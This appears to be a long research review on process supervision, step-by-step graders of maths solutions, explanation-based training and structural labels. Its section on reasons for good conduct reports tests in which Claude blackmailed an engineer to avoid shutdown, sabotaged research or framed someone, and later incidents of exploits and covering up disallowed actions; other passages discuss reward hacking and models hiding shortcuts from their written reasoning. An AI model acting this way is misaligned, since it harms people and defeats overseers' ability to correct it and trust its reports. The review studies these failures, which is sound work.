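These two graders trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large step-trained grader replaced the human annotators and labelled the same solutions both by step and by outcome. Step labels produced a better grader than outcome labels at every amount of data. But a few step labels produced about as good a grader as many outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between the two kinds of label.

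Lightman and colleagues deliberately trained only the grader and left the solver unchanged, so their 78.2% is evidence of better selection and not of a change in the solver's reasoning.

### Measuring a grader with ProcessBench

Later studies mostly test graders on *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions that language models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, and the grader has to do the same. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

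F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. A grader that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. Studies usually report the average F1 over four groups of problems.

Half of the solutions have a right final answer, but some of these still contain a wrong step. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step rises from 3.5% in school arithmetic to 51.8% in the hardest group. Invalid traces similarly became more common on longer word problems.

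### Choosing which solutions to label

Choosing solutions that the grader misjudges can reduce the number of labels needed. Lightman and colleagues mostly labelled solutions that their current grader rated highly but ended in a wrong answer, since the grader had to be wrong about at least one step. In the experiments with smaller models, this made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

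That method depends on knowing which answers are wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the grader's uncertainty to choose which solutions to label. The grader has many output layers, which start from different random weights and share the rest of the network. An annotator labels a solution only if the layers' average verdict on a step is less than 95% certain, or if the layers disagree by more than a small threshold. With a pool of 100,000 solutions, labelling a half chosen this way gave an F1 of 67.3, the same as labelling all of them. Labelling a random half gave an F1 3.3 points lower.

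The annotator was another language model, QwQ-32B, so the method saved computing time but no human effort. The study's best grader, with an F1 of 75.0, also needed a much larger pool of solutions. Duan and colleagues filtered more than a million and kept about 60%.

In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found even more redundancy in a collection of 3.17 million automatically labelled steps from problems with images. A grader trained on a well-chosen 10% of the solutions was as good as one trained on the full collection. The most useful solutions mixed correct and incorrect steps and had reliable labels on the correct ones. But the selection relied on the labels, so it reduced the amount of training needed, not the amount of labelling.

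The graders described so far output a number for each step. The grader in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), trained on about 1% of Lightman and colleagues' labels, is a language model that writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdicts. With as few as 8,000 step labels, it did better than number-only graders trained on far more. According to Fan and colleagues, its training also relied on a large reasoning model, which wrote the example checks that the human labels were used to filter.

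### Grading steps without step labels

Developers can also derive step labels from final answers. In the most common method, Monte Carlo estimation, the solver continues from each step several times, and the step counts as correct if some continuation reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of compute, and it can label a wrong step as correct when a later step repairs the error.

In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled steps without using continuations. They marked every step in a solution as correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. Many of these labels are false, because solutions with wrong answers often begin with correct steps. In Lightman and colleagues' data, 73% of the labelled steps were correct, although only 14% of the solutions were.

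To limit the damage, Sun and colleagues let the grader divide its probability among three verdicts: right (pʳ), wrong (pʷ) and a neutral "buffer" (pᵇ). For a step with the label "correct", the loss is

−log(pʳ + βpᵇ),

where β is 1 with probability pᵇ and 0 otherwise. When β is 1, the grader gets credit for staying neutral, so a false label does less harm. When β is 0, only the "right" verdict counts. Without this random element, the grader could avoid any loss by choosing the buffer every time. The last step gets no buffer and counts more heavily than the others, because it is most closely tied to the answer.

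This grader reached an average F1 of 53.0, not far below the 56.5 of a grader of the same size trained on the 800,000 human labels. It did worse in the hardest group, where it accepted 72.6% of sound solutions but found the first mistake in only 27.7% of faulty ones. Its score also varied erratically with the amount of training data. It scored 49.1 when trained on 20% of the solutions but only 41.7 when trained on 40%.

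*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes another way to learn from outcomes. The grader's score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training makes this score predict whether the answer is right. Because the log probability of a solution is a sum over its tokens, the score splits into a separate amount for each step. Fan and colleagues retrained such a grader on 197,000 solutions, and it reached an F1 of only 41.5. A score that adds up to a good prediction for the whole solution can still be badly distributed over the steps.

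*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader without step labels or final answers. To score how plausible a step is as the first mistake, the method puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after that one, then sums the log probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to these marks. Scoring several solutions in one sequence makes the judgments more reliable. The grader is then trained to choose positions with high scores. It was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same language model judging one solution at a time. Since training included no outside information about correctness, the grader's knowledge of mistakes must have come from the original model, which makes this a nearly pure case of elicitation.

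### How verdicts on whole solutions train a grader of steps

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, gave the best results of those that need no step labels. It works as follows:

1. The grader reads a problem and a solution divided into steps.
2. It writes out its reasoning about the solution, then a verdict on each step, and finally a verdict on the whole solution.
3. A program compares only the last verdict with the truth. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
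4. The grader does this several times for the same solution. Training makes every token more likely in responses that earned more than the average reward, and less likely in the rest.

In one of the paper's examples, a solution gives 0 raised to the power 5^6431564 as 1, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. Suppose the grader checks it eight times. In five responses it finds that the solution confuses the base with the exponent and rejects the answer, and in the other three it accepts the answer. The average reward is 5/8, so training reinforces everything in the five correct responses, including the reasoning and the verdicts on each step. The grader gets no direct feedback on which step was wrong, but finding that step helped it judge the answer.

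| Grader | Labels used to train it | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 800,000 human step labels | 56.5 |
| 14B model that writes out its checks | About 8,000 step labels, plus checks from a larger model | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
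| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

Graders now need fewer labels largely because they start from better models. Both small Qwen3 models, when only instructed to check the solution, already did better than the two graders trained on human step labels, which used older models. OpenAI's o1-mini did better still. TIPS also depended on reasoning the model could already produce. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model give its verdicts without writing its reasoning first, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it wrote its reasoning.

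They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let Z be the grader's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the truth about the whole solution, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

The left-hand side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the whole solution, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty implied by the grader's final error rate Pₑ, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain even if all the step labels were known. If the grader starts with no idea (1 bit), ends with a 10% error rate (0.47 bits), and the step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.

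The theorem's bound doesn't guarantee that the grader can find the mistake. Reasoning that contained only the final verdict could satisfy it, because "this solution is wrong" already implies that some step is probably wrong.

A grader can get better at judging whole solutions without a matching improvement in judging steps. During TIPS training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly, but its F1 on steps rose at first and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut for recognizing wrong solutions without checking them properly.

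OpenAI said in 2023 that it was unknown how far the benefits of process supervision would extend beyond mathematics. On tool-use tasks, TIPS raised average accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. The smaller gains make sense because a model can fail such a task by leaving something out, without taking a clearly wrong step.

Finding mistakes more accurately also did little to improve answer selection. After TIPS training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 for finding mistakes was 25 points higher, but when it had to choose among eight solutions from another model, it picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training.

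### When outcomes can replace step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether a learner that sees only total rewards can do as well as one that sees a reward for each step. In their model, a solution has H steps. At each step, the solver is in a state s, takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a). Process data lists all these rewards, while outcome data gives only their sum R.

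Their method estimates the missing rewards by least squares. From a given class of reward functions, it chooses the one that minimizes

Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

over all solutions in the data. The learner then fills in the step rewards and continues as if it had process data. This can work because solutions share steps. If a solution with steps A and B earns 1, and one with A and C earns 0, then B must be worth 1 more than C.

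Jia and colleagues proved that, for any solver π, the estimated and true average rewards differ by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of solutions in the data, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. Each state-action pair has a ratio, the probability that π reaches it divided by the probability that the solver that produced the data reaches it, and C is the largest of these ratios.

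Each step that the new solver will take must therefore appear reasonably often in the data, but whole solutions like its own need not. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state is the step number. If the data comes from random choices and the new solver always takes the first option, then C is 2, because each of its steps appears in half of the data. Its complete solution appears only about once in a million. Comparing whole solutions directly would put about a million in the bound instead of 2, which made learning from outcomes look much harder.

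This condition is much harder for a language model to meet. Its state is normally all the text so far, so reaching the last step in a given state means having written one particular solution word for word. In the example, C would also be about a million. The advantage holds only if many different texts count as the same state, as in the semiautomata of Rajaraman and colleagues.

The proof also assumes that the class contains the true reward function. Jia and colleagues describe outcome supervision as no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors", but those factors can be large. The number of solutions the bound requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for 20 steps.

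The guarantee also applies only to the total reward, not to individual steps. If two steps always occur together in the data, least squares cannot determine which one earned the reward, though this doesn't affect the total. Outcome data can therefore replace step data when the aim is a high score, but a developer who wants the solver to use a particular procedure may still need to know which step earned the reward.

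A second result applies when the developer can run a solver onwards from any step, as in Monte Carlo estimation. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step with the chance of success after it can lead to a worse solver. Rewarding the change in that chance, known as the advantage, avoids this problem. A step that lowers the chance from 90% to 80% then gets a reward of −0.1, and one that raises it from 10% to 40% gets 0.3.

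### What step rewards changed in the solver

Uesato and colleagues used their graders to train solvers. In one version, the solver proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the grader trained on steps picked the best, and the solver continued from there. The solver then trained on the finished solutions. In other versions, it trained on complete solutions with the right answer, or on those that the grader trained on outcomes rated highest. Annotators read 200 solutions with right answers from each system.

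| Solver's starting point | Further training rewarded | Grader that chose the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Nothing | Step-trained | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Highly graded steps | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Outcome-trained | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Highly graded solutions | Outcome-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
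| Five examples in the prompt | Right answers | Outcome-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Highly graded solutions | Outcome-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The rewards made no clear difference to the written steps of solvers that had already trained on human solutions. But the graders chose the best of 96 solutions in every comparison, which could hide an improvement in the typical solution. When the solver wrote just one solution, step rewards reduced wrong answers from 41.1% to 34.4%, and rewards for right answers reduced them to 35.0%. Uesato and colleagues did not count faulty steps in these single solutions.

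The last two rows contain the best evidence of a change. Both solvers started from the same prompt, and an outcome-trained grader chose both solvers' solutions. The solver rewarded for right answers had a faulty step in about 25 of its 200 solutions, compared with 11 for the one rewarded for high grades. In one faulty solution, the solver correctly found that someone uses 12 face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the difference is uncertain because it depends on how many annotators had to see an error. The rates were 2.1% and 2.6% if both had to see it, and 22.8% and 8.4% if one was enough.

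The grader in this comparison learned from outcomes, so the improvement did not require human step labels. Uesato and colleagues measured the improvement in the solver's written steps and did not examine its activations, so the solver may have learned to reason more soundly, or only to write steps that graders and annotators accept.

With more training on step rewards, a solver can learn to exploit features that the grader rewards without getting better at the problems, which is known as reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues found that this happened quickly when they trained solvers against a grader that had learned from ground-truth labels. Their unsupervised grader led to fewer and milder failures, and training with it gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 4% gain in accuracy over training on rewards for right answers.

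### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty on written reasoning can fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts and penalizes it whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. If the model then mentions fewer shortcuts, it may not be taking fewer, and its reasoning may have become a less reliable record of what it does.

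The parity models of Tsilivis and colleagues couldn't find the answer without their written steps, so any change in how they wrote the steps also changed how they solved the problem.

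## Explanations and structural labels that settle an ambiguous task

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a small extra signal can determine which one a model learns. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to pick the odd object out of four. During training, the odd object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any one of these was enough to find it. When the odd object was later different for each feature, agents trained on rewards alone chose by colour 55% of the time. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations naming a single feature chose by that feature 86–96% of the time.

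### One feature out of three

Each agent was a small network that started from random weights and had no knowledge of language. It saw an image of a room on a grid and chose an object by walking onto it, which earned a reward of 1 for the odd one and 0 for any other. In a training episode, the room might contain three blue striped squares and a red dotted triangle. A test episode might contain these objects:

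| Object | Unusual feature |
|---|---|
| Red striped square | Colour |
| Blue striped triangle | Shape |
| Blue dotted square | Texture |
| Blue striped square | None |

The agent's choice shows which feature it goes by. In training, that choice would have made no difference to its reward.

A program generated the explanations. In the shape condition, for example, they named the shape of an object when the agent stood next to it. After the agent chose, they gave the reason the choice was right or wrong, such as that the object's shape was unique. A separate output network learned to predict these sentences from the same memory that the agent used to choose its actions, and training added the prediction error to the main loss as an auxiliary loss with a weight of 0.033. The agent never received the explanations as input, so it did not need them at test time.

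| Feature | Chosen without explanations | Chosen after explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Predicting the explanations could separate the features because colours and shapes occurred in different combinations across episodes. A triangle might be red in one episode and green in the next, so an agent that tracked only colour could not predict the word "triangle". Once the agent's memory held the shape of each object, a rule based on shape became easier to learn. In a related task, agents learned to predict the explanations well before they mastered the task. The parity labels that steered permutation tracking may have worked similarly, by changing what the model learned first.

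### What the explanations had to contain

Because the shape, colour and texture conditions all used explanations of the same form, extra training or exposure to language can't explain why the agents followed different features. Each condition had only three runs, but the effects were much larger than the variation between runs.

Lampinen and colleagues tested uninformative explanations on other versions of the task. In the basic version, only one feature marked the odd object, and this feature varied between episodes. Agents with explanations solved 91.3% of episodes, while agents without them solved 61.9%, mostly those where position or colour marked the odd object. Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones were no better than none. Explanations that fitted the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing eventually worked about as well as the full ones, but agents learned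 much more slowly from them.

A harder version gave agents a wand that could change one feature of an object. Agents had to experiment over three trials to find out which feature earned a reward, then use it in a fourth. Without explanations, they got about 25% of the hardest episodes right, which is chance level. With explanations that named the rewarded feature and depended on their choices, they got 90.5% right. In this version, explanations that did not depend on the agent's behaviour did not help.

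The benefit of predicting explanations did not come from the amount of information predicted. Agents that reconstructed the whole image had far more to predict than a short sentence, but they still did not master the basic task. Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help either, and it reduced the benefit of predicting the explanations. These results may not extend to every setting. Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study of language tasks that found no improvement from using explanations as training targets.

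They did not vary how often explanations appeared in the ambiguous task. The closest test was in the grid world, where agents normally had up to 16 time steps to predict the explanation of a reward. Cutting this to one step slowed learning only slightly. But the explanation still appeared after every choice, so this result is weak evidence about whether explaining one episode in ten or a hundred would be enough.

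Choosing one of three features takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information in principle, and a person could learn the intended rule from one sentence. These agents needed many repetitions because they were learning the words and the task together. A model that already understands language might need far fewer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The evidence is behavioural and comes from out-of-distribution tests. The agents may have represented only the feature named in the explanations, or they may have represented all three and acted only on that one. Lampinen and colleagues did not use probes or patching to find out which.

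### Two rules for English questions

English yes-or-no questions have a similar ambiguity. A learner could turn "The newt does sleep" into "Does the newt sleep?" by moving either the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front. The two rules give different questions for "The newt who does sleep doesn't swim".

| Rule | Resulting question |
|---|---|
| Word order: move the first helping verb | Does the newt who sleep doesn't swim? |
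| Structure: move the main clause's helping verb | Doesn't the newt who does sleep swim? |

Children learn the structural rule even though they rarely hear questions that rule out the word-order rule. Linguists have long debated whether this requires an inborn preference. Neural networks often learn the word-order rule instead. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported this for transformers trained on artificial sentences. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues found the same tendency in models trained on transcripts of speech to children.

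The most direct remedy is to include training examples on which the rules disagree. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), recurrent networks trained on data that included some of these examples learned whichever rule the examples followed, and got the first word of every test question right. Outcome supervision is enough in such cases. An extra signal is more useful when a developer has no examples that separate the rules, or hasn't noticed that the task is ambiguous.

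### Parse trees

In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) kept the question examples ambiguous and added an auxiliary loss based on parse trees. A parse tree divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. For example, the phrase "is very happy" in "he is very happy now" divides into "is" and "very happy".

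The loss encourages the model to represent each phrase independently of the words around it. Let hⱼ be the activations of a few chosen attention heads after word j, scaled to length 1. For the words from i to j, the independence score is

I(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖,

where orth(x, y) is what remains of x after removing the part that points in the direction of y. Each term is 0 if the two lists of activations point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The first term compares the activations at the end of the phrase with those just before it, and the second compares them with those just after it.

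A phrase can be split after any of its words except the last. The score for splitting it after word q is

s(q) = I(i, q) + I(q+1, j),

and if the parse tree splits it after word p, the loss is

log Σ exp s(q) − s(p),

with the sum taken over all possible splits. For "is very happy", suppose the correct split scores 3 and the other, "is very" and "happy", scores 2. The loss is then about 0.31, compared with 0.69 if both had the same score. Adding up this loss over all phrases rewards the model for making the correct tree stand out in its activations.

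Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the ambiguous examples for 500,000 updates, applying the tree loss to two of the eight heads in the second layer on every twentieth update. On new sentences where the rules disagree, the loss raised the average share of questions with the right first word from 42.1% to 99.6%. Accuracy with the loss levelled off after an average of 43,000 updates, of which only about 2,150 used parse trees. On a similar task, changing verbs from past to present tense, the loss raised accuracy from 47.2% to 90.4%, though this took almost as many updates as training without it.

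### Sentence meanings

A model can also learn about structure from what sentences mean. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers on 50,000 sentences to copy and 50,000 to turn into questions. They trained other models to also translate every input sentence into a logical formula, so "The newt does sleep" became Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)), where ιx.Newt(x) means "the newt".

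Models with and without the formulas were both perfect on new sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules disagree, models with the formulas produced the structural rule's first word 60% of the time, compared with 5% for models without them, averaged over ten runs. The models seldom got the whole question right, so these results are evidence only about which helping verb they moved.

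The formulas may have helped by giving information close to the missing answers. The training data included formulas for sentences on which the question rules disagree, although it did not include their questions. For "The newts who do fly don't see the yak", the formula was

¬See(ιx.Newt(x) ∧ Fly(x), ιy.Yak(y)).

The formula starts with ¬ ("not") because the main verb is negated, and the correct question starts with "Don't" for the same reason. Yedetore and Kim offer this parallel as one possible explanation. If this explanation is right, the formulas were only one operation away from the answer, like the running sums in multiplication.

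The comparison changed when Yedetore and Kim trained larger models for longer, 300,000 updates, in two formats. When the models learned to translate an input into an output, those trained without formulas were still below 50% after 100,000 updates, while those trained with formulas mostly stayed above 75% after the first 10,000. When the models predicted every next word, some runs without formulas eventually followed the structural rule perfectly, but others showed only a slight preference for it. With formulas, the preference appeared sooner and varied much less between runs.

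### How much annotation the structural rule needs

These experiments do not establish the minimum supervision needed, because Yedetore and Kim supplied a formula for every training sentence in both of their experiments, and Nandi and colleagues used an automatic parser to label the whole question dataset.

Nandi and colleagues varied the share of parsed text for a larger model trained on news articles. They tested it with SyntaxGym, which checks whether a model's word predictions follow English grammar. The model scored 71.9 without the tree loss and 80.0 when all of the text was parsed. Parsing 1% of the text was enough to beat the model without the loss, and the score generally rose with the share. Random trees gave a score of 71.8, so the gain on SyntaxGym depended on correct parses. On BLiMP, another grammar test, random trees produced 1.2 points of the 2.6-point gain, so part of that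 improvement did not depend on correct structure.

Parsed text from a different source helped less reliably. When a model trained on Wikipedia articles took its parse trees from news, its SyntaxGym score rose from 69.4 to 73.7, but it became worse at predicting a second collection of news text. Adding some ordinary training on the parsed news fixed this.

Annotation may not be necessary. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) reports that, on five artificial datasets, transformers consistently learned structural rules when trained to predict every next word, but often did not under other training objectives. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier training on large amounts of ordinary text can also give models a preference for structural rules. But Yedetore and Kim's runs varied, and Nandi and colleagues' unassisted models averaged 42.1%, which suggests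 that next-word prediction is less dependable than the 2024 result implies. For question formation, the extra labels therefore mainly made the structural rule more reliable and faster to learn.

### Trees in the activations

Nandi and colleagues also used the activations of the news model's selected heads to recover the tree with the highest independence scores at each of the 16 layers. The trees were nearly random at the first layer and became steadily more accurate up to layer 12, where training applied the loss. At that layer, they scored 95.2 out of 100 for agreement with the parser. Accuracy fell back to near random by the last layer.

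This is evidence that the labels changed the model's internal representations, and that earlier layers helped to build the tree. But, as with the running sum, training itself made the tree readable, so finding it at layer 12 does not show that the model uses it. The model scored better with correct trees than with random ones, which suggests that it does, but patching would test this more directly. Nandi and colleagues did not report the layer analysis for the question models, so the evidence for those is behavioural, as is the evidence from Yedetore and Kim's two experiments.

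Structural labels can also weaken a shortcut without teaching the right rule. Nandi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 1.3 billion weights to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its accuracy on familiar examples but reduced it from 50.3% to 1.9% on a test designed to expose shortcuts. With the tree loss, the model scored 43.5% on that test, which avoided most of the drop but was still worse than before fine-tuning.

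### Reasons for good conduct

Examples of good conduct can be ambiguous too. A model that declines to blackmail someone in a story may have learned a general principle or only how to respond to such stories. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested whether reasons would help.

The tests placed Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, used such means in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it on several sets of conversations, all generated by Claude.

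| Training conversations | Amount | Unethical conduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which Claude behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

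To get responses with more reasoning about values, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions when it generated them, then removed the instructions before training. In one set of instructions, they asked Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Claude still declined the unethical option but discussed the ethics of the choice in more depth.

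In the advice conversations, Claude only gave advice to a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to let automated systems take more defensive action on a power grid without human approval. These conversations were much less like the tests, but they worked as well as about 28 times as much data from test-like situations.

The reasons in these conversations were rationales in Claude's visible responses, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off its separate reasoning before answering.

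### Whether the reasons made the difference

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Some responses generated without the extra instructions also included reasons. In one, Claude refused to sabotage a competing system, saying that doing so would compromise its integrity. The extra instructions may also have changed the tone, amount of thought and quality of judgment, as well as the number of reasons.

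Advice alone was not enough either. To produce the final dataset, Claude rewrote each response to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical conduct in the tests was 19%, close to the rate after training on situations like the tests without extra reasoning. The content of the responses therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of situation. Rewriting the users' questions made little difference.

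Lampinen and colleagues paired the same rewarded choices with explanations of different features, which let them show that the content of an explanation determined the direction of generalization. A comparable test for Claude would pair the same decisions with different reasons, such as honesty in one dataset and deference to people in another, then check whether the models differed in new situations where these reasons support different actions. Kutasov and colleagues tried instructions about honesty, deference and other values, but compared them by how much they reduced unethical conduct. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) is closer to this idea. According to Anthropic's summary, it shows that teaching a model the content of its written specification shapes how it generalizes from later alignment training.

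Three million tokens is small compared with 85 million, but it is still a lot of text. The token count also doesn't measure human effort, since people wrote the constitution and designed the procedure, while Claude wrote the conversations. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test how few conversations would be enough.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, without demonstrations of how to handle the test situations. Training on a large collection of this text reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments on a smaller Claude model, improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. This approach needed far more text than training on the advice did, with one collection exceeding 300 million tokens. Blackmail was still falling as the collections grew.

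### Results on separate audits

Low rates of unethical conduct on the original tests can't show whether a model has learned a general principle, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on situations like the tests had almost eliminated unethical conduct on those tests but did not reduce misconduct in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training can make a problem harder to detect without making the model much safer.

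Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like the tests. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models differed in many other ways.

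Another Anthropic project had more success with direct training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods for each of ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once, which may have made it harder to succeed with a narrow fix. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. However, the agents worked on one failure at a time, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' audit looked for a wide range of misconduct.

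Models that do well in these tests and audits may still misbehave elsewhere. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied Kutasov and colleagues' techniques to every released model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) still reported notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. We can't tell from these incidents how the models would have behaved without the training, but they make it risky to assume that including reasons in a dataset will give it broad effects.

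Kutasov and colleagues' evidence is mainly about out-of-distribution behaviour. They also give an example in which the trained model, in its written reasoning, considers blackmail and rejects it as a violation of its values. Such reasoning is also output, and Lindsey reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. To find out whether training on reasons changes how a model decides, researchers would have to examine its activations as well as the reasons it writes.

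## Graph search: when supervising every step teaches a shortcut

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a small transformer to predict whether a path connects two nodes of a graph. With a loss on the last step only, the model was 84% accurate on long paths (ten links), where guessing would give 50%. With a loss on every step, it did no better than guessing. The label at each step was the final answer, which the model often couldn't have computed yet, so the extra losses rewarded guessing.

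### One link per repetition

The task is to decide whether a chain of one-way links in a graph leads from a source node to a target node. Chen's model is a single transformer block that runs repeatedly, updating a list of activations for every node. A small readout network then takes the activations for the source and target and outputs yes or no.

A mask limits each node's attention to itself and the nodes directly linked to it, so information travels at most one link per repetition. If the path is s → a → b → c → r, the activations at r can't contain information about s before the fourth repetition. As this predicts, the trained model's accuracy on paths of up to eight links was at chance with one repetition too few and perfect or nearly perfect with enough.

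The mask makes it possible to check part of the learned procedure from the answers alone. After one repetition, a model that follows links can only guess about a 12-link path. A model that does better than chance must be using some statistical cue, such as the number of links at the source.

### One loss or many

Chen trained the models on paths of one to five links with five to eight repetitions, and tested them on paths of up to 12 links. The loss was

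L(α) = (1 − α) · CE(ŷ(T), y) + (α/T) · Σₜ CE(ŷ(t), y),

where y is the correct answer, ŷ(t) is the model's answer after repetition t, T is the number of repetitions, and CE is the same −log p loss as in next-token prediction. With α = 0, only the last answer counts. With α = 1, the answers after all repetitions count equally. The table gives averages over five runs of models with 256 activations per node.

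| α | 12-link paths after one repetition | 10-link paths | Average for 6, 8, 10 and 12 links | Training accuracy over all repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 84% | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 69.4% | 50% | 75.0% | 94.1% |
| 1 | 65.4% | 51% | 74.8% | 96.9% |

The first column shows that the models with per-step losses had learned a statistical cue, and their training accuracy suggests the same. If all five path lengths were equally common, a model that followed links and guessed until the information arrived would average 80% accuracy over five repetitions and 87.5% over eight. The model with α = 0 was close to 87.5%, and the other two were well above it.

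Even a small weight on the early answers had this effect. With eight repetitions and α = 0.1, the first seven answers together made up 8.75% of the loss, but accuracy on ten-link paths fell to chance in every run.

The harm appeared only in wider models, those with more activations per node:

| Activations per node | Longer paths, last answer only | Longer paths, every answer | Training accuracy, every answer |
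|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75% | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| 256 | 83.6% | 74.8% | 96.9% |
| 384 | 87% | 75.1% | 98.3% |

At a width of 128, models trained either way got no further than eight links. With greater width, the models trained on the last answer reached ten links, and at 384 all five runs were 88–100% accurate at that distance. In the models trained with a loss on every answer, the extra width instead improved the fit to early answers.

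Their constant 75% averages near-perfect accuracy on paths of six and eight links with chance accuracy on paths of ten and 12. A cue that is right 65–70% of the time can't explain near-perfect accuracy on eight-link paths, which were longer than any in training, so Chen's claim that such a model "abandons genuine message-passing" is too strong. The model seems to have learned to guess early and follow links later, losing the extra distance that greater width could have given it.

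### Asking before the model can know

For the four-link path above, a developer could give the model either of two labels after each repetition:

| Repetition | Final answer | What the model can work out by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | connected | not reached yet |
| 2 | connected | not reached yet |
| 3 | connected | not reached yet |
| 4 | connected | reached |

Only the last column contains intermediate labels. Chen used the labels in the middle column, which repeat the outcome and add no information about the steps. Without a shortcut, a model can't do better than an even guess on the first three steps, so using any cue that correlates with the answer lowers the loss. Chen argues that these cues take up capacity the model needs for following links. This explanation fits the results, but Chen neither identified the cue nor trained a model on labels like those in the last column.

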